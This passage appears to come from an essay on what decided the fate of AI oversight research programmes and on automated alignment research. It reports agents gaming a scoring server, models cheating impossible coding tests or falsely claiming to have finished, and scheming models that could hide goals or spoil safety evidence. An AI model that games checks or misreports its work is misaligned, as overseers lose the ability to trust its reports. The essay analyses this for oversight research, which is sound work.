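Smith and colleagues called their results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They changed direction because other projects had poor results too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes on many more datasets and found that the autoencoders rarely did better than other methods. Where they seemed to help, simple alternatives usually worked as well. Other groups had disappointing results when they used autoencoders to make models forget something or to steer their behaviour. These projects were not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both DeepMind's study and Kantamneni's. But the tasks were different enough that one badly chosen test could not explain all the failures.

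DeepMind's team still didn't know why the method had fallen short. Harmful intent might not be a simple concept inside the model, or the autoencoders might have learned it badly. The researchers had also become unsure whether a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe. They didn't need to settle this to choose what to work on next. The large investment in autoencoders had made most sense if they were going to transform interpretability, and in that case someone should have found it easier to beat the simple methods. Linear probes worked and took little compute, and the team later helped add them to Google's protections against misuse.

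Shah and Farquhar write that most of the effort has moved to other topics, but the decision was closer to pausing work on the method than to dropping it. The team kept using autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour, said what might lead it to resume the work, and later released a new set for outside researchers.

Debate has not faced such a clear test, partly because one is harder to design. Autoencoders had to compete with linear probes, which already worked and took little compute. Debate is meant for work where ordinary supervision will stop being good enough, so its supporters can accept a small benefit today and expect a larger one later. That argument is reasonable, but it also lets them discount the kind of evidence that counted against autoencoders. For debate, the closest equivalent to a linear probe is probably a single critique, which gave most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues'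 experiments with fewer resources. DeepMind could train one model with a full debate and another with a single critique, on a task its developers already care about. If full debate did no better on any of several such tasks, the case for it would start to weaken as the case for autoencoders did.

### How often results decided

The table leaves out Mission Alignment and Preparedness, which were not oversight research programmes.

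| Programme | Evidence at the time | Decision | Documented cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, human debate studies | Dishonest debaters could hide errors in long arguments | Work lapsed by 2021 | The result changed its researchers' minds; no company reason |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Encouraging early weak-to-strong results | Dissolved in 2024, staff moved to other groups | OpenAI cited better integration; Leike cited priorities and computing power |
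| Anthropic, debate | Better judges, but no clear gain from stronger debaters | Recommendation to continue, then few published signs of debate | None |
| Google DeepMind, debate | Mixed results without debate training | Continued, with more experiments | Debate training still untested |
| Google DeepMind, Deep Alignment | No oversight result cited | New group for current Gemini models | Similarity to future models, lasting effects of early choices, short timelines |
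| Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders | Mostly negative results on practical tasks, from several projects | Most effort moved elsewhere | The results |

Research results clearly decided one of these six cases, the one in interpretability. They also contributed to the end of OpenAI's debate work and shaped what DeepMind tested next. Organisational conflict and the loss of senior staff did most to end Superalignment. The role of product needs is harder to judge. Leike blamed them, OpenAI did not, and DeepMind's reasons for working on Gemini concern safety, although the work also improves a product. Six publicly known cases can't reliably show how often each factor is decisive, but they do show that good results do little to protect a programme whose leaders have lost an internal argument.

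The public record probably understates how often research results decide a programme's fate. Journalists report resignations, but a team that gives up after a poor pilot has little reason to tell anyone. In *Announcing*, a post about OpenAI's new alignment blog, a member of the alignment team recalls finding more safety research inside the company than expected, much of it with no place to be published. OpenAI's *Hello World* says the blog is for work that would not otherwise have been published. Even DeepMind's study of autoencoders, the best-documented case of a null result changing a company's priorities, appeared in a collection of findings that its researchers did not think suitable for a paper. If they had released only formal papers, the study might never have become public.

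Accounts of conflict are also biased, because people who leave in anger are more likely to speak than people who stay. Most of Kahn's sources were anonymous. But some former employees may have said less than they knew, because OpenAI's exit agreements put their shares at risk if they criticised the company. A funder who hears that a company has closed an oversight team should therefore ask for the team's results and the reason for the closure before changing an estimate of how likely the method is to work. If the company will provide neither, the closure should lower that estimate only slightly.

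## What decided the fate of programmes outside the companies

Nonprofits and their funders publish more of their reasoning than AI companies do, but they explain why they start a line of research much more often than why they stop. For example, the nonprofit Ought tested whether people can check a long argument by dividing it among themselves. It published inconclusive results and a list of improvements, but apparently no follow-up.

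### Ought's experiments with film reviews

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought, an organisation meant to find ways for machine learning to help people think. Ought's early research was on factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex intellectual work even if each member sees only a small part of it. Iterated amplification relies on this idea, because no single person could take in all the information a superhuman system had used.

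Language models could not yet do the work, so people filled every role. In *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast, Ought's Jungwon Byun explained that one person would read a whole text and another, who had read much less, would have to evaluate the first person's work.

Ought (2020) reported its last such experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using several subclaims backed by quotations. Someone else who had read the review picked quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps. One judge might estimate how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, while another checked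 a single subclaim against its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step did.

Ought collected 2,722 judgements and compared these full arguments with two simpler versions.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
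| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The last two columns matter most, because judges divide the work only when they use the full arguments. Ought could not show that full arguments did better than quotations alone, and some of the judges who used full arguments had also seen more text.

Even the 69% is generous. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims, so Ought relied on the more sceptical judges. It chose, after seeing the data, how sceptical they had to be. Accuracy on the full arguments was 59% and 55% under two other settings it reported.

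Ought hoped that arguments five levels deep would eventually work better than these two-level ones. But if every step must pass, longer arguments are harder to get through. The full arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and 42% of the true ones passed. If judges' errors were independent, they accepted a sound step about 81% of the time. An argument five levels deep with the same branching would have about 150 steps, so judges would have to accept more than 99% of sound steps to match that 42% pass rate, while still catching the bad step in a false argument.

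The rules of the experiment caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", but he meant these as insults to immature adults. The rest of the review made this clear, but no short passage did, and the person rebutting the claim could only quote short passages. Ought suggested allowing rebuttals in people's own words. Other errors are harder to blame on the rules. A reviewer can spend two paragraphs showing that a film is avant-garde without ever saying so, and someone who sees only a few quotations may not realise it. Ought expected larger arguments to help here too, but did not test this.

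This experiment should hardly have changed a funder's estimate of factored cognition. The scoring was flexible, Ought's own staff wrote the claims knowing what the experiment was for, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. Ought acknowledged these problems and proposed choosing its analysis in advance next time.

### Why Ought changed course

As far as the public record shows, Ought did not run these experiments again. It later wrote that it had wrapped them up at the end of 2019, so it had already stopped when it published its list of improvements. It was not short of money, since it announced $3.8 million in new donations in February 2020 (Ought, 2020).

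By that October Ought had built Elicit, a tool for forecasts that rest mainly on human judgement, such as whether a court will overturn a ruling. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argued that better forecasts were valuable in themselves and that the work would be a "proving ground" for delegating thinking to AI. A model cannot easily learn long-range forecasting from results that take years to arrive, so people need another way to judge its reasoning. Ought still described factored cognition and debate as unproven, but it thought AI would probably need methods like them to exceed human performance, so it had evidently not concluded that the idea had failed.

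In 2021 Ought turned Elicit into a research assistant that finds and summarises scientific papers, and presented this as a continuation of its alignment work. Ought wanted developers to supervise the steps of a system's reasoning, because a system rewarded only for final results may learn to score well without achieving what its developers intended. Elicit therefore divides a literature review into small tasks that people can inspect.

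The founders gave more personal reasons on the podcast. Byun said that she and Stuhlmüller were "product people at heart", and that research has an effect only if somebody else builds it into a product. Stuhlmüller said that their approach was in many ways the same, and that if good models had existed in 2017 they could have run their human experiments on models instead. Neither cited the film-review results as a reason for the change. The disappointing scores may have made a product more attractive, but improving language models and the founders' preferences are enough to explain the decision.

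Other researchers had to guess what had happened to Ought's experiments. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) reported the results on the forum LessWrong. Around 2023 Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in alignment discussions, asked there whether this had been the final update. He noted that the experiments were not very conclusive and that Ought had talked about doing more, and asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment methods based on factored cognition. By September 2025 nobody had replied to him there.

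Ought's decision to stop is probably very weak evidence against its idea, because it had not yet determined whether the idea or the test was at fault. Elicit's later success does not settle the matter either. Elicit became a company in September 2023 with $9 million in investment, and Latent Space reported that it passed $1 million in annual revenue four months after launch. Customers evidently find it useful to divide research into steps. But an oversight method has to work even when someone is choosing which step to falsify, and that does not happen in an ordinary literature review.

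### Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding Ought

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made its first grant to Ought, of $525,000, in May 2018, before there were results to judge. *Ought — General Support (2018)* explains that the funder considered the approach important and neglected, that Paul Christiano, whose judgement it trusted, was excited by the plan, and that Stuhlmüller seemed ready to notice problems and adjust. It also mentions small signs that Ought was well run, including a place in a Stanford start-up programme.

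Open Philanthropy planned to ask every year how research and testing had progressed. Its grant investigator, Daniel Dewey, expected to lean strongly towards renewal if progress looked "impressive to us and our technical advisors". So research progress was the main test, but Open Philanthropy did not say what would count as impressive or which finding would lead it to stop funding.

Open Philanthropy gave Ought another $1 million in November 2019, as the experiments were ending, and $1,593,333 in 2020. The two grants made up most of the $3.8 million that Ought announced in February. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* says the funder saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. It cites no experiment. The film-review results had come out only a month before Ought's announcement, so the committee may have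 decided without them.

Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, also gave Ought $900,000 of his own money in that round. His expertise was a good reason to consult him, and his donation shows that his enthusiasm was sincere. But he had done much to develop the theory of amplification that Ought was testing, so his enthusiasm was not independent evidence. A funder in this position would do well to also consult someone who doubts the theory.

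Open Philanthropy was right that Stuhlmüller would adapt. He redirected Ought towards work that he and Byun thought more useful, and the organisation continued to attract support. Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) records a further $358,000 for general support, citing Elicit and Ought's case for supervising reasoning. The original research question fared much worse, because the money was for the organisation as a whole and Ought could drop the experiments without being obliged to answer it.

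### How UK AISI chose debate and spread its grants

UK AISI's alignment team chose debate as its first worked example in 2025, even though it acknowledged in its agenda that, in theory, obfuscated arguments would probably prevent existing versions from producing even approximately honest systems. The team hoped that prover-estimator debate, then unfinished, would fix this.

The team started with honesty because it thought that a superintelligent system would probably have to be honest to be safe, and that people could ask an honest system whether a plan might cause harm. They could also use such a system for other alignment research with less fear of sabotage. Honesty seemed easier to define and check than most other goals, and several existing agendas already aimed at something close to it. Debate was one of these, and years of theory and experiments had turned its weaknesses into problems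 that mathematicians could work on. OpenAI's human studies, though discouraging, therefore helped define the new programme. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, was leading research at the institute, which probably also influenced the choice.

One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to work, but thought that many of the problems it raised would be worth solving anyway. The team agreed that some of the resulting ideas should be independent of debate. This is a good reason to start an agenda that is unlikely to succeed, provided that someone can name the parts that would still be useful if it failed. Research on exploration hacking would be useful because other training methods face the same problem, while a theorem about one debate protocol's scoring rule probably would not.

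UK AISI spread its grants much more widely than its own research. The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. AISI reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether the work could lead to action. Good earlier results could help an applicant on several of these, but were not a separate criterion.

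The 60 projects differ enough that few would fail for the same reason. The nonprofit LawZero is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could shape AI behaviour, and a Stanford group is trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. All three could continue if debate turned out to be useless. The variety also appealed to outside donors. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company contributed because no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and because it wants to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading laboratories.

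### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Irving left UK AISI in 2026. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a nonprofit there. No research result prompted his departure. When he left DeepMind, he had believed that most of the safety research he cared about fitted best inside an AI company, but he now called that view "a bad take". He thought that companies' access to frontier models, their culture and some groupthink had limited them to a narrow range of strategies.

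Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts of the alignment team joined him in launching Resolution that June. Resolution hoped to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million at first. It argued that one large organisation could use its leaders' scientific reputations to attract other theorists, and expected researchers from different fields to make faster progress if they talked every day. It also expected that a large organisation could more easily raise money and afford the security that companies may require before sharing their best models.

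In July Coefficient Giving gave Resolution more than it had asked for. Resolution says the grant is worth $160 million, of which $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The base includes a small budget for grants to others. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. The sum is about 50 times what Coefficient Giving gave Ought in three grants, and more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

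The published conditions do not mention experimental results. Six weeks was too short for a new human debate study like that of Michael and colleagues, so the funder must have relied on what was already known about the ideas and the people. The grant agreement may contain unannounced research milestones.

Very little has been reported about why Coefficient Giving made the grant. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes its chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", but the quote doesn't explain the decision. In 2021, by Cotra's account, the same funder was unsure whether to prioritise sandwiching experiments. Outsiders can't tell whether it changed its mind because of later experiments or because of shorter timelines, more money and a well-known team.

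### What each decision rested on

Research results did not clearly decide any of these cases. They mattered most at UK AISI, where the team used a known failure to choose what to work on. Ought changed course just after an inconclusive experiment, but its founders gave other reasons for the change.

Judgements about people mattered more. Open Philanthropy named Christiano and Stuhlmüller in its reasons for the first Ought grant, and an unknown team could hardly have raised $160 million within weeks of its launch. The Alignment Project reviewed applications more formally, with outside experts and a moderation board, but it also scored the applicants' ability.

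In almost every case, funders or managers wanted to spread their bets, though they did so in different ways. Ought described its donors as taking a "hits-based" approach, which means accepting many failures to get a few very large successes, and Ought was one of their many bets. The Alignment Project spreads its bets across 60 separate teams, so one manager's blind spot can damage only a few of them. Resolution runs all its projects within one organisation. Its research directors will have a lot of freedom, but they all report to Irving. He can move people quickly from a failing project to a better one, but he could also keep a favourite going for too long without any outside funder noticing.

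### Should early results count for more?

Funders have good reasons to look beyond early results. A new organisation has no results to show, and its first experiments are often its least reliable. If Open Philanthropy had made every grant depend on a positive finding, Ought would have had a strong incentive to choose easier claims or report only the settings with the best results. Researchers are also unlikely to leave secure jobs for a programme that could close after one bad result.

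Hits-based giving can justify continuing after a null result, but only up to a point. Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of working and success would be worth 20 times the cost of the next grant, so the expected value is twice the cost. If an experiment with an even chance of being adequate then gave a null result, the error rates used earlier would put the chance of success at about 6% and the expected value at about 1.3 times the cost, so the funder should continue. A second null result, from an experiment with unrelated flaws, would lower the expected value to about 0.8 times the cost, and the funder should stop. These numbers are invented, but any funder who accepts long odds has a limit of this kind, and none of these funders has published one.

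The main argument against renewing programmes on reputation and expert impressions is that a good reputation outlasts many failed experiments, and the people best placed to judge an agenda are often its inventors or their friends. If renewal depends on whether progress looks impressive to them, an agenda can survive for years on interesting problems and new protocols. Conditions tied to hiring and computing could make this worse, because an organisation can meet them by growing, whether or not its research is going well, and a larger staff is harder to disband. Resolution's willingness to count negative findings as successes may be reasonable, but it also makes failure harder to define. The closest thing to a test is Resolution's plan to raise larger sums elsewhere after demonstrating success with partly automated research, but it has not defined that success.

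Ought's history also suggests a different danger. Its funders were patient and the organisation survived, but its work on factored cognition lapsed without a clear conclusion, so later researchers did not learn whether to avoid the idea or pick it up again. Closer attention to results might have led to one more experiment, comparing deeper arguments with simple quotations under scoring rules fixed in advance.

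Funders could reduce both dangers and still give long-term support to people they trust by letting an organisation change direction whenever it likes, provided it publishes a short account of each agenda it leaves. The account would include the unpublished results, the reason for stopping and what would make the work worth resuming. Coefficient Giving could ask the same of each research area inside Resolution. A few pages of this kind from Ought in 2020 would have answered the question Wei Dai later asked.

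## How automated research and short timelines change the value of experiments

Ought used people in every role because no model could do the work. By 2026 AI agents could carry out a whole oversight experiment, from thinking of the method to analysing the results. This makes some experiments much cheaper. Automation also gives oversight research a more urgent use, because a company that lets agents do its alignment research has to know whether to believe their reports.

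### Nine agents and one score

The clearest example is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in April 2026. The researchers asked agents to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. Both models came from the open Qwen family, and the weak one had half a billion parameters to the strong one's four billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Training runs on models this small take less than two hours, so an agent can try many ideas.

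Two researchers set the human baseline by tuning four published methods for seven days, reaching a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The team then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, the means to train models, and access to a forum where the agents shared findings and code. The workspaces contained no correct labels. Agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

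The agents did best with very little direction. The researchers gave each one a vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. In preliminary trials, a fixed workflow made the agents perform worse because it led them to start full training runs before checking an idea in a small test.

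One of their simpler methods uses the weak model's confidence in its own labels. The strong model first makes two training passes over the half of the examples that the weak model labeled with the most confidence. It then makes three passes over all the examples at half the learning rate, so that the doubtful labels change it less. It therefore learns the main pattern from labels that are probably right before it trains on many that are wrong. The method reached a PGR of 0.68, and a human researcher could easily have thought of it.

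The comparison with people makes the agents look better than they are. Two people working for seven days put in far fewer than 800 hours, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also get a score as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test questions, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some gamed the score in ways the team had not predicted. The team disqualified the cheating it found, but 0.97 probably still overstates how well the method works on new data.

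Results on other tasks are more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to judging answers to maths problems and computer programs. They could adjust settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, and those were much less accurate for code.

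The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method corrects doubtful labels using the untrained model's preferences between replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that their own elicitation was at fault, because they had asked the model to choose between A and B without reasoning first. If so, the null result was an implementation failure. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the best method seems not to have been tested in production. This result should barely lower a funder's estimate, though there is still no evidence that the agents' methods help at production scale.

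A deeper limitation of the experiment as evidence about oversight is that the server scored every attempt against correct labels. The agents therefore showed only that a search guided by such labels can find a good method. Whether the method also works where no correct labels exist depends on transfer, and the transfer results were mixed.

### Ten alignment failures

In an August 2026 follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner of Anthropic used agents on problems closer to those of a deployed chatbot. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, retrained small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, inventing facts and agreeing with whatever the user believes. This was not a sandwiching experiment, because the results were scored with benchmarks rather than by a weaker overseer, but it shows what agents can do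 once people have built good measures.

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. On each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

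If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged general ability, and hid one benchmark per problem from the agents.

The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for excessive agreement with users to 96% for exploiting flaws in a stated goal. All ten did better than the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test on larger models, so audits provided a cleaner check. In these audits, another AI held conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and the retrained models behaved better in almost all of them.

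Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At roughly $4 per agent-hour, five agents working that long would cost about $130 in model use, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

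Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people, because people submitted each idea once and could not improve it after seeing a score. On three of the seven problems, no human idea that preserved the model's general ability scored above zero. People would normally notice such a failure in a first trial and fix it. The result better supports the claim that agents can cheaply search through many methods than the claim that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

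In the most realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet spent about 60 hours on this, and its roughly 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced these scores, whereas production training has to cover much more than ten problems. Even so, the result suggests that agents could soon do a useful part of the work on failures that people already know how to measure.

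### Designing measures becomes the slow part

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. People need to find measures that agents can optimise without overfitting to quirks of the test. The August study supports this, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people then refine the most promising ones.

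Agents do not yet seem able to take over the design work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations and had its staff score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may have high standards, but those are the relevant standards for evaluations meant to guide research.

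Automated searches also make null results more convincing, because agents can try a hundred versions of a method and put the same effort into the baseline. If none of the hundred versions of debate beats open consultancy on a suitable task, one badly written instruction is a much less likely explanation. Agents also record every failed attempt by default, and a funder could ask for those records.

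A positive result becomes less convincing when it is the best of many. If 150 methods have no effect and each score has a standard error of two points, the highest score will typically be about five points better than using no method. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own figures, since each winning score was the best of roughly 150. Researchers can correct for this by testing the winner once on new data not used in the search. The budget should include this test from the start, because new data can easily cost more than the search when the work needs expert judgement.

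### Research that people cannot easily mark

Anthropic's researchers picked problems with a clear score because those suit automation. The company said that the April result did not make the models "general-purpose alignment scientists". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that much of alignment research has no such score, and that agents could therefore mislead people badly without intending to.

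Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of it is also systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

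They imagine agents researching whether the next model is safe and producing an overall assessment of how likely it is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. They assume the agents themselves are not scheming. The assessment can still be wrong because reviewers miss an error in a study or because people combine sound studies incorrectly.

Human research also contains errors, but agents' errors will probably be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove only the mistakes people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, and the model being tested could infer from it what the test is for. Agents can also produce far more papers than people can read carefully, and people may eventually be unable to follow some of the agents' arguments.

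Combining the evidence is difficult because copies of the same agent are likely to share blind spots. Suppose, for example, that ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, that this assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and that none would detect scheming if it were false. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least one in 20. Even if every study were well conducted, an assessment that treated their errors as independent would understate the risk by a factor of about half a million.

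Current models sometimes produce work that only looks successful. Bowkis and colleagues note that on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished 29% of the time. These failures are fairly easy to catch, and they don't show that models can already fool a careful reviewer about a research conclusion.

The paper's main claim rests on argument, with no estimate of how often these errors would occur or survive review. Experiments with people make the claim plausible. For example, Recchia and colleagues' freelancers became more confident on average in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them online. Those questions had known answers, and judging a body of alignment research is harder.

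Bowkis and colleagues discuss scalable oversight as one of two main remedies, but they doubt that existing protocols are ready. Dividing a question into parts leaves people with smaller judgements that may still be fuzzy, and most protocols have no good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Prover-estimator debate does require the estimator to judge how subclaims are related, but Guan and Hou's small models never learned to play it properly. The other remedy is to train agents on tasks people can check and rely on the training generalising to tasks they can't. People would still need some way of knowing that it had generalised, which is hard when they can't check the work.

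Anthropic's researchers do not really dispute this. Chen and colleagues cite the paper and limit their conclusions to work that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The disagreement is more about how much of the remaining work people can make measurable. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as planning a research project, but nobody has demonstrated that yet.

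### How much of the problem better evaluation could solve

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a clear measure improves, as in Anthropic's two studies. In normal science, they have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can settle disagreements with further experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about the arguments, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

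Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science. AI agents could do huge amounts of it, including experiments on oversight and generalisation, and the results would later help people evaluate agents' conceptual work. He also distinguishes between checking a piece of research and checking the process that produced it. We trust a colleague's paper partly because we know the colleague was trying to get it right. If people could establish the same about an AI, they would not have to find every error in its work.

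For example, suppose researchers can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two, but not at level three. They could train a model on the first two levels, measure how well training on level one carries over to level two, and use the result to predict the model's performance on level three. Carlsmith warns that a scheming model could deliberately spoil such evidence. The method also relies on the assumption that the step from level two to level three resembles the step from level one to level two. Irving rejects this assumption for the step past human ability.

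Carlsmith differs from Bowkis and colleagues mainly over what counts as evaluating an experiment. The April study is easy to evaluate in the sense that anyone with the data can check that PGR rose. But it takes a fuzzy judgement to decide whether the rise is evidence about people supervising systems much more capable than themselves, and that judgement would matter most in a safety assessment. Carlsmith is probably right that agents can produce a great deal of sound experimental work, but Bowkis and colleagues are right that people need more than sound experiments to know when to trust the next system.

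In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at UK AISI, Griffin (2026) gives a reason why this may affect alignment research more than research that makes models more capable. Griffin points out that feedback is often either direct or safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but much less informative.

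Someone training an AI to make money can move gradually from safe, indirect tests to riskier, direct ones, starting with imaginary investments, then making real ones, and finally letting the AI run a company. Mistakes are expensive, but people can usually learn from them. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. Alignment researchers therefore have to rely on safer, less direct evidence, and all sandwiching experiments provide evidence of this kind.

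If this is right, automation will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Chen and colleagues expect something similar for a more practical reason. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each test took about half an hour. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works for days, and tests for it will be slow. Griffin thinks the conclusion depends partly on whether capabilities improve smoothly. A commenter on the note argued that they have so far, with ever smaller gaps between releases, so lessons from one model would mostly apply to the next.

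Another commenter noted that funders and chief executives have the same difficulty, since somebody has to understand the whole argument for safety, and funders and executives may be unable to tell whether that person is right. A funder who uses agents to evaluate grant proposals or research results would be relying on the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues consider least reliable.

### Forecasts in November 2026

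These questions would be less pressing if automated researchers were decades away. METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

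METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

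Largely because of that assessment, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would choose its AI researchers over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the member who expected the AI researcher soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

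Evidence from ordinary work points to a later date. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

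The doubling time can be used to convert these disagreements into months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With horizons doubling every four months, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about five months. A gap of 33 to 41 times would shift it by 20 or 21 months, or longer if Naam is right that horizons in real work are also growing more slowly. So even on a fairly sceptical reading, oversight researchers have a few years, not decades, and a funder should take 2027 seriously without planning for it alone.

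### What short timelines do to priorities

Slow human studies lose the most value. Michael and colleagues collected data for seven months, and if time horizons double every four months, they more than triple in that period. Any AI debaters in a study that long would be out of date before anyone analysed the results. The results might also arrive after companies had decided how far to rely on automated researchers.

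Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that companies will make that decision within a year. A three-month study would inform the decision either way. An 18-month study would be too late in 60% of cases, so it would have to be 2.5 times as useful as the shorter study to be worth the same money. If the chance of a decision within a year were only 20%, it would have to be only 1.25 times as useful. A change in the forecast can therefore reverse the choice between a quick pilot and a careful study.

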